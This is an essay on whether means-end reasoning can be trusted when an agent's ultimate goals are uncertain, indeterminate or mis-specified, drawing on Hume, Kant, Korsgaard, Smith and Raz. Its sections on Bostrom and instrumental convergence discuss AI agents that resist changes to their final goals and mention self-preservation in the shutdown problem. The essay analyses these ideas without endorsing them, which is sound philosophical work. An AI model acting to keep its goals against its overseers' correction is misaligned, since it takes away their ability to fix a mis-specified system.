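# Whether instrumental rationality can be trusted when terminal goals are uncertain or mis-specified

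## Terminal and instrumental goals, and three ways a goal can be defective

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to one's goals. A traveller who wants to be in Boston by noon exercises it by catching a train that gets there in time. Few people doubt that the skill is useful to someone who has a sound goal and knows what it is. The dispute is about agents who do not know their ultimate goals, have not made them definite, or have adopted a wrong version of them. Some philosophers hold that reason can only serve goals and cannot judge them, while others think it can find better ones. Among those who accept that an agent may be in doubt about its goals, some recommend hedging across the candidates and some forbid it, while others advise learning more first or pursuing goals less forcefully.

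Suppose Joan chooses jobs by salary. She reads contracts closely and negotiates well, and every job change she has made in ten years has raised her pay. How much this benefits her depends on what she wants.

Perhaps she cares about both wealth and time with her family but does not know which she cares about more. Her goal is *uncertain*. There is an answer, and someone who had watched her closely for years might be able to tell her what it is. Or perhaps she wants "a good life" but has never settled what it would contain. Her goal is *indeterminate*, meaning that it is not definite enough to rank the offers in front of her, and even a close observer would have no answer to give her yet. Or perhaps she once wanted money for what it would bring and now treats the salary itself as the good life. Her goal is *mis-specified*, meaning that the goal she pursues differs from the one she really has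 or ought to have. The salary is a *proxy*, a stand-in measure that has replaced the true goal.

### What makes a goal terminal

A terminal goal, which philosophers also call a final end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it leads to something else it wants. Aristotle drew this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something further, because the chain would never end and desire would be "empty and vain". He thought that knowing where the chain stops should help a person live well, as a visible mark helps an archer. Joan's case involves wealth, which Aristotle said cannot be the good we are looking for because it is merely useful for getting other things.

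The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, put the distinction into a formal sketch of a decision-maker with four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome if the agent takes a given action. The agent then works out the *expected utility* of each action, which is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up:

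EU(action) = sum over outcomes of [utility of outcome × probability of outcome given action]

In Yudkowsky's example, a man's sister has pneumonia. She will either live (utility 1) or die (utility 0). Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so he gives it.

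Penicillin has no utility of its own in this calculation. The brother values it only because he believes it raises his sister's chance of living. If he instead believed she had a 0.3 chance with the drug and a 0.9 chance without it, the expected utilities would swap and he would fight to keep it from her, but the utility of her living would still be 1. A change in an agent's beliefs about what leads to what changes its instrumental values but not its terminal ones.

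Strictly speaking, such a simple model has no instrumental goals, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Yudkowsky explains that instrumental goals appear once the model includes chains of causes. If getting into the car reliably leads to the shop, a planner can save effort by first aiming to get into the car and then working out how. But the sub-goal is only a shortcut, so someone who wants chocolate from the shop would not tear off the car door with a steam shovel just to get in.

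According to Yudkowsky, the brother can hold his sister's survival as a terminal goal even though he would not save her if her recovery somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. His refusal seems to make her survival merely instrumental, because it depends on the consequences, but the model's outcomes are complete histories. "She recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is a separate outcome with its own very low utility, which can still include the value of her life in itself.

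Because instrumental goals depend on beliefs, there is a rough test for whether Joan wants a raise as a means or for its own sake. Suppose a friend convinces her that another £20,000 a year would change nothing else in her life. If she loses interest in the raise, she wanted it as a means and had a false belief about what it would do. If she wants it just as much, salary has become a terminal goal for her, at least in part, and only then is there a case for calling her goal mis-specified. The distinction matters because evidence about what money buys can correct the false belief, but it won't change a goal that doesn't depend on such beliefs.

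Calculating expected utility doesn't help an agent spot a bad goal. In *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. If a year on a sound boat is worth 200, a year on a leaky one 20 and a year at home 100, the boat is the better choice, with an expected value of 110. If a year at home is worth 120, staying home is better. Thoma notes that expected utility theory places no requirement on the content of an agent's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. Each defect in Joan's goals is in the values she starts with, so she could have any of these defects and still calculate perfectly.

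### Not knowing a goal and not having settled one

An uncertain goal and an indeterminate one feel much the same, since in either case Joan has two offers and cannot choose between them. *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (Williams, 2016) presents a deliberately simplified model that helps to distinguish them. An option scores *x* on one source of value and *y* on another, and its overall value is A*x* + (1 − A)*y*, where A is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the rate of exchange between the two.

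Let *x* stand for wealth and *y* for time with family. Suppose a bank job in the city scores 90 for wealth and 30 for family, while a job near home scores 50 and 80. If A is 0.4, the job near home scores higher overall, by 68 to 54. If A is 0.7, the bank job scores higher, by 72 to 59. The overall scores are equal when A is about 0.56.

If Joan's goal is uncertain, A has a true value that she could in principle learn, but if her goal is indeterminate, A has no single true value. Some weightings may still be plainly wrong, such as giving her family no weight, but Williams proposes that within some range, say from 0.4 to 0.7, no single weighting is correct. The bank job is better in part of that range and worse in the rest, so neither job is determinately better, and introspection won't help Joan because there is no correct weighting for her to discover.

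This is also not a tie. Williams borrows a test from the philosopher Ruth Chang, which is to improve one option slightly. If A were exactly at the break-even point, one extra point of wealth would make the bank the better choice. With A unsettled, the extra point moves the break-even weight from about 0.56 to 0.55, which is still well inside the zone, so Joan is as stuck as before. Means-end reasoning can still decide some cases. If the bank's wealth score rose above 125, the bank would win at every weight in the zone, and Joan could take the job without settling what A is.

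A real Joan may be worse off than the one in the model, because someone who wants "a good life" may not even have a list of ingredients to weigh. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle, distinguishes a means that causes a settled end, as a drug relieves pain, from a constituent, whose existence itself counts as achieving all or part of the end. Joan cannot look for causes of a good life until she has some idea of its constituents, and skill at finding causes does not give her that idea. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle thought working it out was partly an intellectual problem and a job for practical wisdom. Richardson, in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, likewise holds that people often do well to specify an end more concretely before they act on it, and that the difficulty is doing so without being arbitrary.

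### Whether human goals divide so neatly

The example of Joan assumes that her wants are already sorted into terminal and instrumental goals, but Yudkowsky himself doubts that people can do this sorting. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take reducing crime for a terminal goal, when it matters because crime destroys lives and happiness. People can test their values by asking whether they would still do one thing if another were true, but he calls these efforts "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology" and concedes that we do not know what our own values are.

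That point assumes that terminal goals exist but are hard to identify. A more radical doubt is that there may be no clean division between terminal and instrumental goals. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, points out that a person can go for a two-mile run both for its own sake and for the sake of health. The same run may also be a constitutive end, since running is more a way of getting exercise than a cause of it. An instrumental goal can also become terminal over time. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, yet some people come to want it in itself, even more than they want to spend it. He concluded that for them money has become a part of happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica*, objected that this contradicts Mill's claim that pleasure is the only thing people desire. The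 objection damages Mill's hedonism, but it doesn't undermine his observation that means can become ends.

Terminal goals may differ from instrumental goals only in degree, as the goals that are hardest to replace. A child starts with a few wants, finds strategies for meeting them, and builds other strategies on those. Eventually, so much depends on some early strategy that the adult would keep it even if its original purpose no longer mattered.

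That may well be right as psychology, but the difference in the penicillin case remains. Plenty of people work for decades at jobs they never love and would quit if the pay stopped. Schmidtz describes a surgeon, Kate, who might pursue her career purely for prestige or as an end in itself. If she stops caring about prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon in the first case but keeps it in the second. It therefore seems best to treat "terminal" and "instrumental" as roles. A single want can have both roles at once, in proportions that change over time, and theorists can calculate the loss from mistaking one role for the other.

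This does make the mis-specified case harder to diagnose. If Joan's love of money has become part of her happiness in the way Mill describes, then salary is now one of her goals rather than a proxy for another. An outsider who still wants to call it a mistake has to argue that she *ought* to want something else, which is much more contentious than saying she has lost track of what she wants.

### Coherence, reasons and what "trust" could mean

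Suppose Joan intends to earn as much as she can and believes that this requires taking the bank's offer, but does not intend to take it. An observer can see that something has gone wrong without having a view on whether high pay is worth having. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Structural Rationality* (2023), Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this kind of failure structural irrationality, because the person's attitudes do not cohere. The fault lies in the combination of attitudes, so Joan could fix it either by taking the job or by giving up the goal. Substantive rationality, by contrast, means responding to the reasons one has. To judge whether someone is substantively rational in intending to go to medical school, we need to know what information she has about her chances there, the costs, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

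Philosophers disagree about whether both deserve the name "rationality". Those who reserve it for coherence cite the case of Lois, who eats a piece of fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that the only reasons that count are those a person's evidence makes available to her. Some writers argue that the two notions are then the same, but *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) defends a deep distinction between them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), a paper on whether rational agents tend to preserve their goals, makes a related distinction between means-rationality, or adopting suitable means to an end, and ends-rationality, or choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Whichever usage is right, a person can be coherent and still do something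 she has decisive reason not to do.

Saying that Joan can trust her means-end reasoning might therefore mean any of three things. The least demanding is that her reasoning achieves her stated goal. She set out to raise her salary and it has gone up, so her reasoning has an excellent record by that measure.

A stricter standard is whether she achieves her real goal. Kolodny and Brunero, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), describe a man who wants health more than anything but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke, and so intends to light up. These two intentions fit together but work against what he most wants. Failure by this standard need not come from the goal. Another of their characters wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that in fact holds petrol, and she only needs to know what is in the bottle. Yudkowsky appears to have the stricter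 standard in mind in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009), where he defines instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values" and rejects the idea that the rational act could differ from the right one. He also admits that we do not know our own values, so people may fall well short of instrumental rationality and have no easy way of finding out. And where a goal is indeterminate, the standard cannot rank options that win at some permissible weightings and lose at others.

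The most demanding standard is that Joan's reasoning leads her to do what she has most reason to do. She could achieve her real goal and still fail this standard. Kolodny and Brunero give the extreme case of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will start one, and intends to press it. He is coherent, has the facts right, and has not mistaken his own desires. He ought to press the button if reasons come from desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires. On the second view, his competence makes matters worse. Followers of David Hume and their critics disagree about whether he has made a mistake in reasoning or merely wants something terrible.

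## The view that reason serves goals and cannot judge them

Hume claimed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions, by which he meant desires of every kind. In his view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no error of reason. He held that people use beliefs to work out what leads to what, but that a belief alone moves nobody to act. Reason can therefore find a way to get what a person wants, but it cannot judge whether she wants the wrong thing. *Gift Game Metatheory* connects game theory's idea of rationality with these passages. Confining reason to means spares theorists endless argument about what rationality is and gives them a simple model of decision, though the paper considers that model worthless for understanding human action as a whole.

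One argument for this view is that criticism of a goal seems to work by connecting it with something else the person wants. Suppose a friend tries to argue Joan out of chasing a higher salary. The friend might say that the hours will ruin her health, which will move her if she wants to be healthy, or that her children hardly see her, which will move her if she cares about them. If she cared about neither, it is hard to see what the friend could add that would show a fault in her reasoning rather than in her character. A Humean concludes that all reasons come from wants, and that deliberation is about how to satisfy them.

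Kolodny and Brunero, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish two versions of this desire-based theory. On the subjective version, a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole, if her circumstances were as she believes. The objective version uses her actual circumstances instead. The woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has reason to mix the drink on the subjective version but not on the objective one. The objective version fits the warning a bystander would give her, while the subjective version explains why nobody would call her irrational.

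Neither version refers to what a person *thinks* she wants, so a Humean can criticise goals more than the slogan about slavery suggests. If Joan pursues salary while her desires as a whole favour time at home, a Humean can tell her that she is failing by her own standards, but not that her desires, taken together and with the facts in view, are the wrong ones.

Better reasoning also looks like an improvement by the agent's own standards. Thoma's boat had an expected value of 110, against 100 for a year at home. If a free inspection settled whether the boat was seaworthy, the agent would take a sound boat, worth 200, and otherwise stay at home. The expected value would rise to 150, so the inspection is worth 40. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that information never has negative value in formal models of this sort. The models assume that the agent does not value ignorance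 for its own sake and that others cannot see what it knows. Under those assumptions, any agent gains from knowing more, whatever its goals.

### Intelligence and the choice of goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* rests on a similar separation of means from ends. It holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "intelligence" he means something close to instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. An extremely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island or to calculate the digits of pi. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that nobody should expect a clever enough machine to notice that making paperclips is a silly goal and take up art instead.

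Bostrom's thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also restricts the thesis to what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that great intelligence might lead an agent to beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs would produce matching desires. Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis by blocking this objection, but the thesis does not require Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs motivate, a strong enough standing desire could override them. An agent might also have any level of intelligence without ever acquiring beliefs about what is good.

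The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this pattern of concern irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because his argument requires only that such a man could be excellent at prediction and planning. Bostrom also allows that there could be objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, since a machine could lack whatever faculty grasps them and still be a superb planner.

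So the orthogonality thesis is much weaker than Hume's view. A person can accept it and still think that the madman's love of nuclear war is a failure of reason, as long as they don't consider it a failure of planning. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also leaves open whether reason can judge goals.

The madman is a harder test for the desire-based theory itself, because both versions imply that he ought to press the button. A Humean might reply that a real man would have other desires, for food or company or a future, that a nuclear war would frustrate. Often that is true, but the verdict then depends on which other desires he happens to have, and Kolodny and Brunero can stipulate a man whose desire for war outweighs everything else he wants. A better Humean reply accepts the verdict but takes "ought" to mean only that pressing the button suits his ends, and adds that everyone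 else has excellent reason to stop him. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody can truthfully tell the madman he has a reason not to press the button, which most people will probably find unacceptable. If reasons come from value rather than desire, he does have such a reason.

### Taking the means or dropping the goal

It is possible to agree that the madman's attitudes fit together without agreeing that he ought to press the button. Consider a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. There are two ways to state what coherence requires of him:

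- *Narrow scope:* if he intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending the murder, then he ought to intend the murder.
- *Wide scope:* he ought to see to it that, if he has that intention and that belief, he intends the murder.

On the narrow reading, the ruler ought to intend a killing simply because he has his ambition and his belief. On the wide reading, the "ought" applies to the combination of ambition, belief and intention, so he can satisfy it by intending the murder, giving up the belief, or giving up the ambition. The philosopher John Broome's version of the requirement, which *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out in full, has this wide form. It applies only to means that the agent believes will not come about unless he intends them. Coherence therefore requires the madman either to press the button or to stop wanting the war, but it does not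 determine which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* collects several objections. Suppose the ruler cannot give up his ambition or his belief. He can then be coherent only by intending the murder, so if people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, he ought to intend it after all. Michael Bratman replies that people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves, and a man who cannot revise his ends is not governing himself in that part of his life. But the ruler may not know that his ambition is fixed. He could deliberate carefully and decide to act on it, which looks much like self-government. The problem is worse for the madman, because being unable to give up his desire may be part of what makes him mad.

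The other main objection to the wide reading is that it treats all ways of becoming coherent alike. A ruler who is unwilling to murder can become coherent by talking himself out of a well-founded belief that power requires it, but he seems less rational than one who resigns. This objection seems right, and it is evidence that coherence is only one part of rationality. But it gives no reason to return to the narrow reading, on which wanting power strongly enough would justify murder.

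Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and denies that having a goal gives anyone a reason to take the means to it. A would-be murderer cannot create a reason to poison his victim by making the death his goal. Reasons for means come from whatever makes the end worthwhile. Raz's *facilitative principle* holds that someone with an undefeated reason to do something has reason to follow any one of the available plans that would make it possible, whether or not she has adopted it as a goal. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and is indifferent to feeding her two-year-old. She has reason to feed the child, and it would be very odd to add that she has no reason to buy the food.

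If Raz is right, skill at finding means is valuable only when the ends it serves are, so the madman's skill has no value. Even a worthwhile end does not justify every means to it. Kolodny and Brunero cite Ryan Millsap's example of Kenny, who has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is a means to the display, and baking a giant loaf is a way of baking a loaf, but the giant loaf would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. Someone who considers only one step at a time can pursue a sub-goal in a way that defeats the larger goal it was meant to serve.

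Raz still has to explain why a murderer who forgets to buy the poison seems irrational, if he had no reason to buy it. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, he argues that people who adopt a goal believe it is worth pursuing, and so believe they have reason to take the steps towards it. The forgetful murderer fails to respond to reasons as he sees them. People who ignore evidence show the same general fault, so Raz sees no need for a special principle of instrumental rationality. This is persuasive for people, who mostly do think well of their goals, but it would not explain what is wrong with an agent that pursued a goal without believing it worthwhile. Kantians object to Hume on different grounds, arguing that taking means to an end already commits a person to standards for the end itself.

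### How much means-end reasoning demands

Even without any standard for ends, economists and many philosophers think that serving one's goals requires maximising expected utility. Thoma disputes this in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). Her main example is a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, in which one of a hundred lottery tickets decides the prize:

| Prize in millions of dollars | If ticket 100 is drawn | If one of 90–99 is drawn | If one of 1–89 is drawn |
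|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lottery C therefore gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and lottery D an 11% chance of $1 million.

Many people prefer B to A, because B is safe, and C to D, because the chances of winning are close and C's prize is much bigger. No utilities u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the three sums of money fit both preferences, because preferring B to A requires 0.11 × u(1) to exceed 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0), and preferring C to D requires the reverse. The theory assumes that tickets on which two lotteries pay the same cannot affect the choice between them, but these people let tickets 1–89 affect it.

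The usual argument against these preferences concerns choices over time. Suppose Frieda has them and learns, before choosing, that the ticket lies between 90 and 100. In either problem, she now chooses between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. If she takes the sure million, then in the second problem she has in effect chosen D, which she would have rejected at the start. She would even pay beforehand to bind herself to C, and so lose money that a more consistent agent would keep.

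Thoma replies that whether Frieda makes a mistake depends on what her ends are. If her attitudes to the gambles themselves are among her ends, she serves them at each moment and nobody has shown that she is irrational. If only the outcomes matter to her for their own sake, paying to bind herself is a mistake, but she can avoid it by sticking to her plan, without changing her preferences. Either way, means-end rationality permits more than expected utility theory does. In her doctoral thesis, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), Thoma argues that the theory's core requirements bind only agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time. This raises the question of whether a rational agent must want its goals to be stable.

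### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Bostrom thinks an agent usually has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still pursues them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates the point with a machine that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. The machine needs some criterion for comparing the two goals, and since it has not yet switched, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably keep its old goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards preserving desires even among agents whose desires are random.

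Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it, or want to become compassionate, or discard part of a goal that is unlikely to be worth the resources needed to store it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) adds a case in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it, under threat, to care about ecosystems instead. Switching goals may then be the best way to get paperclips. In all these cases, the agent still uses its old goals to decide whether to change them.

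*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what serves one of an agent's goals need not serve the whole set. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it also applies to Joan's case. She might serve her goals as a whole better if she stopped caring about salary.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler make a more radical objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success likelier, but deny that means-end rationality requires it:

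1. Means-end rationality requires an agent to take the required means to goals it has.
2. While the agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed at it by abandoning it, because any such failure comes later.
3. Once the agent has abandoned the goal, the goal is no longer its own, and nothing requires it to take the means.
4. So at no time does the agent, by abandoning a goal, fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

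Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day, does not press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She was working towards her goal on the first day, and she could not fail at it on the second because she no longer had it.

An obvious objection is that Marian is already irrational when she decides not to press, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she will not get one without pressing. If she had thrown away her only brush that evening, people would call it irrational right away. Southan, Ward and Semler reply that losing the brush would leave her wanting a blue wall the next morning and unable to paint it, whereas if she loses the goal, she never fails at anything she wants at the time.

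That reply makes irrationality depend on eventual failure, but in ordinary cases the fault is refusing a means one believes necessary. Kolodny and Brunero do call people incoherent only for failing to intend means that they must intend *now*. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit her final paperwork, because she can form that intention later, but Marian has no later opportunity to form hers.

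Under the wide-scope requirement, Marian cannot coherently go on intending a blue wall while refusing to press, but she can give up that intention immediately. Raz similarly describes someone who intends to retire to the seaside in twenty years and, without being irrational, drops the idea after ten. This suggests that the timing argument succeeds for an agent that simply stops having a goal, but fails for one that still has the goal and knowingly lets it lapse.

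Whether an agent would choose to stop depends on how it evaluates the future. Imagine a machine that can make ten objects a day for two days, and can switch from paperclips to cups after the first:

| What the machine maximises | Keep the goal | Switch to cups |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips over both days | 20 | 10 |
| Paperclips on the first day | 10 | 10 |
| Each day's output, scored by that day's goal | 20 | 20 |

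Only the first machine has a reason to keep its goal. The third would switch to any goal that was easier to satisfy. All three could be equally good at finding means, so the tendency to preserve goals depends on the form of the goal as well as on skill. Bostrom's argument works for agents that care now about what happens later, which may include most agents anyone would build, but not for every possible rational agent.

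### The cup-maker that will want paperclips

The forum post *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* argues against the orthogonality thesis with the example of a superintelligent agent whose goal will change. The agent wants to make cups and knows that, from 1 January 2025, it will want to make paperclips instead. Its only option is to start a paperclip factory. If it cares only about cups, it has no reason to do so before that date. Yet intelligence is supposed to be the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes, and the agent knows which outcomes it will desire. The post concludes that intelligence and terminal goals can conflict.

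One reply in the discussion is that the agent may have a single, unchanging goal: cups until 2025 and paperclips thereafter. A utility function with dates in it makes this exact:

U = cups made before 1 January 2025 + *w* × paperclips made from that date on

Here *w* is the value of a paperclip relative to a cup. Suppose the factory takes ten days to build, building it in December loses the agent 200 cups, and the finished factory makes 100 paperclips a day. Starting ten days early gains 1,000 paperclips, so it is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.2.

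If the agent instead values cups at all dates and paperclips at none, starting early means 200 fewer cups and no gain. It will leave the factory alone and try to prevent the change of goal. Predicting that it will want paperclips gives it no more reason to make them than predicting that a rival will want them. Each version of the goal determines what the agent should do, and greater intelligence only helps it work that out. The puzzle seemed to involve a conflict because it did not specify which goal the agent had.

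Anyone who calls the agent foolish for ignoring what it will want in January is assuming that agents ought to give weight to their future desires. Criticising Parfit's man, who knows on Monday that he will mind tomorrow's agony and does not care, requires the same assumption. That assumption may well be true, but it is a claim about what to want, and a Humean will ask which of the agent's present desires supports it.

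## The view that reason can find the right goals

Rationalists about practical reason reject the Humean assumption that only a desire can support a new goal. They hold that a goal can be a mistake even when it fits everything else the agent wants, and that an agent who reasons well enough will notice the mistake and correct it. If they are right, someone with a mis-specified goal has less to fear from her own rationality, because it would eventually lead her to replace the goal.

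Rationalists defend this view in very different ways. Christine Korsgaard, building on Immanuel Kant, argues that even the requirement to take the means to a goal has no force unless some goals have authority of their own. Michael Smith argued that fully rational agents would all end up wanting the same things. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson defend the more modest claim that people can reason well or badly about what a vague goal amounts to.

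### Whether means-end reasoning can stand alone

Humeans usually treat the requirement to take the means to one's ends as the part of rationality that needs no defence. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks why anyone is bound by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from John Broome that shows why this question is hard for Hume. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. The man is plainly irrational, although all his beliefs are true. Hume thought that, strictly speaking, only beliefs can be unreasonable, so he cannot explain what the man got wrong.

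A Humean may answer that the man cannot really have wanted to live. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, objects that this answer turns a rule into a description. If everyone who fails to take the means either did not want the end or made a factual error, then nobody breaks the rule, given what they want and believe. "You really ought to see a dentist" would only be a prediction of what the listener would do if she understood the state of her tooth.

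Korsgaard's own account starts from the difference between wanting an end and *willing* it, which means setting oneself to bring it about. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Merely wanting something does not commit anyone to the means. A person can want a BMW and quite reasonably refuse to work the kind of job that would pay for one.
2. Willing an end does commit her to the means, because it consists in setting herself to bring the end about.
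3. Someone who makes this commitment takes herself to have a reason to pursue the end.
4. If she has no reason to pursue the end, she has no reason to take the means to it.
5. So unless some principle tells her which ends to adopt, nothing requires her to take the means to any of them.

Step 3 is doubtful, because people sometimes pursue things they see nothing good in. A smoker may despise the cigarette she is about to buy, and she can still go about buying it coherently or incoherently. Korsgaard also argues, without relying on this step, that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression divert her never really wills anything, and so hardly exists as an agent. But that only explains why nobody could be irrational all the time, not why the man on the windowsill, who may have been sensible until that night, ought to move.

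The last two steps are harder for a Humean to resist. If the only truth about reasons were that reasons for ends carry over to means, there would be no reasons to carry over. Korsgaard makes a similar point against the view that rationality consists in satisfying one's desires as a whole. The rule "take the means to your ends" does not require an addict to prefer his long-term satisfaction to heroin. Anyone who insists he does not "really want" the heroin has already decided what it is rational to want. The same is true of a Humean who tells Joan she should go home because her desires, taken together, favour it.

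A Humean can accept Korsgaard's argument and keep the desire-based theory. That theory does include a claim about ends, namely that a person's strongest desires, taken together, determine which ends she has reason to pursue. The argument shows that this claim needs its own defence, but not that it is false.

James Dreier, a philosopher sympathetic to Hume, thinks that means-end reasoning has a special status. Someone who never applied it to his goals would not be helped by the extra goal of being instrumentally rational, because he would not take the means to that goal either. Dreier concludes that nobody can have reasons without accepting means-end reasoning, and that all ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because means-end reasoning could be necessary for responding to reasons without determining what those reasons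 are.

Kant tried to find a principle that reason could use to identify the right goals. Korsgaard (2024) reconstructs his argument in *How We Can Be Free*. A rational will must think of itself as free, so it cannot regard anything outside itself as determining what it does. It is also a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws. Its law therefore cannot depend on something it merely happens to accept, such as a divine command. Kant thought the only law left was to act on principles that can hold for every rational being.

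According to Korsgaard, people may act on principles that *could* be laws for everyone and have to act on principles that *must* be. If a rule of making insincere promises could not hold for everyone, Joan must not promise the bank five years of service while planning to leave after one. But a principle of honestly pursuing a high salary presumably could be a law for everyone, so Joan could not use this test to find out whether she has mistaken a proxy for a good life.

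Coherence may not rule out monstrous goals. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) cites Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. A Kantian might answer that Caligula could not want everyone to act on his principle, because other people would then torture him. But if he is willing to be tortured, it is hard to find the inconsistency.

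### Whether rational agents would want the same things

Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) starts closer to Hume, because it explains what is desirable in terms of what people would want under better conditions. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, restates it. In outline:

1. A person's desires are beyond criticism only if she knows which means lead to which ends, has vividly imagined the outcomes, and has made her desires general, coherent and unified.
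2. People could meet all these conditions and still want different things. What was desirable would then depend on the accident of where each person started.
3. So something is desirable only if every possible agent whose desires were beyond criticism would want it.
4. Good arguments change people's beliefs about what is desirable, and rational people's desires follow those beliefs.
5. As the arguments improve, the beliefs will converge, and so will the desires.

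Smith (1994) supported step 5 by observing that moral argument tends to produce agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this inference the Historical Thesis. Sobel (1999) replies in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that much of this agreement arose among people who already shared a moral vocabulary, an upbringing and often a religion, and that some of it depended on bad logic or on the silence of people who could not object. Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning. Even those cases would cover only human beings, while step 3 is about every possible agent.

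Sobel also asks how much rational agents would have to agree on. They need not all like chocolate ice cream, since Smith can treat a taste as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit the wine bar. But Gibbard points out that *ideals* work differently. Someone who opposes cruelty does not want to be cruel even in a situation where she would enjoy it. To converge, rational agents would therefore have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and on the ideals themselves. These ideals go well beyond morality, since some people treat even dressing fashionably as one. If Joan regards earning her own fortune as part of who she ought to be, Smith's argument requires every rational agent either to share this ideal or to show her that it is only a taste.

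Step 3 also implies that if rational agents turn out not to converge, nothing is desirable and nobody has a reason even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that moral commitments do not need such convergence, because people can hold them without expecting every rational agent to agree. Smith's position also requires unanimity, so a single fully rational criminal with no wish to reform would refute it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith never adequately answered Gilbert Harman's version of this objection.

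Smith now accepts that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each revise their beliefs and desires until they fit together. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon arrives at a morality of duties based on what people could agree to. Each has considered the other's premises and found grounds to reject them. To decide which of them reasons ideally, Smith would need to know whose premises deserve belief. The obvious way to find out is to ask what is really desirable, but convergence among ideal reasoners was supposed to answer that question. He had in effect assumed convergence, and the example suggests that more than one set of goals can be coherent.

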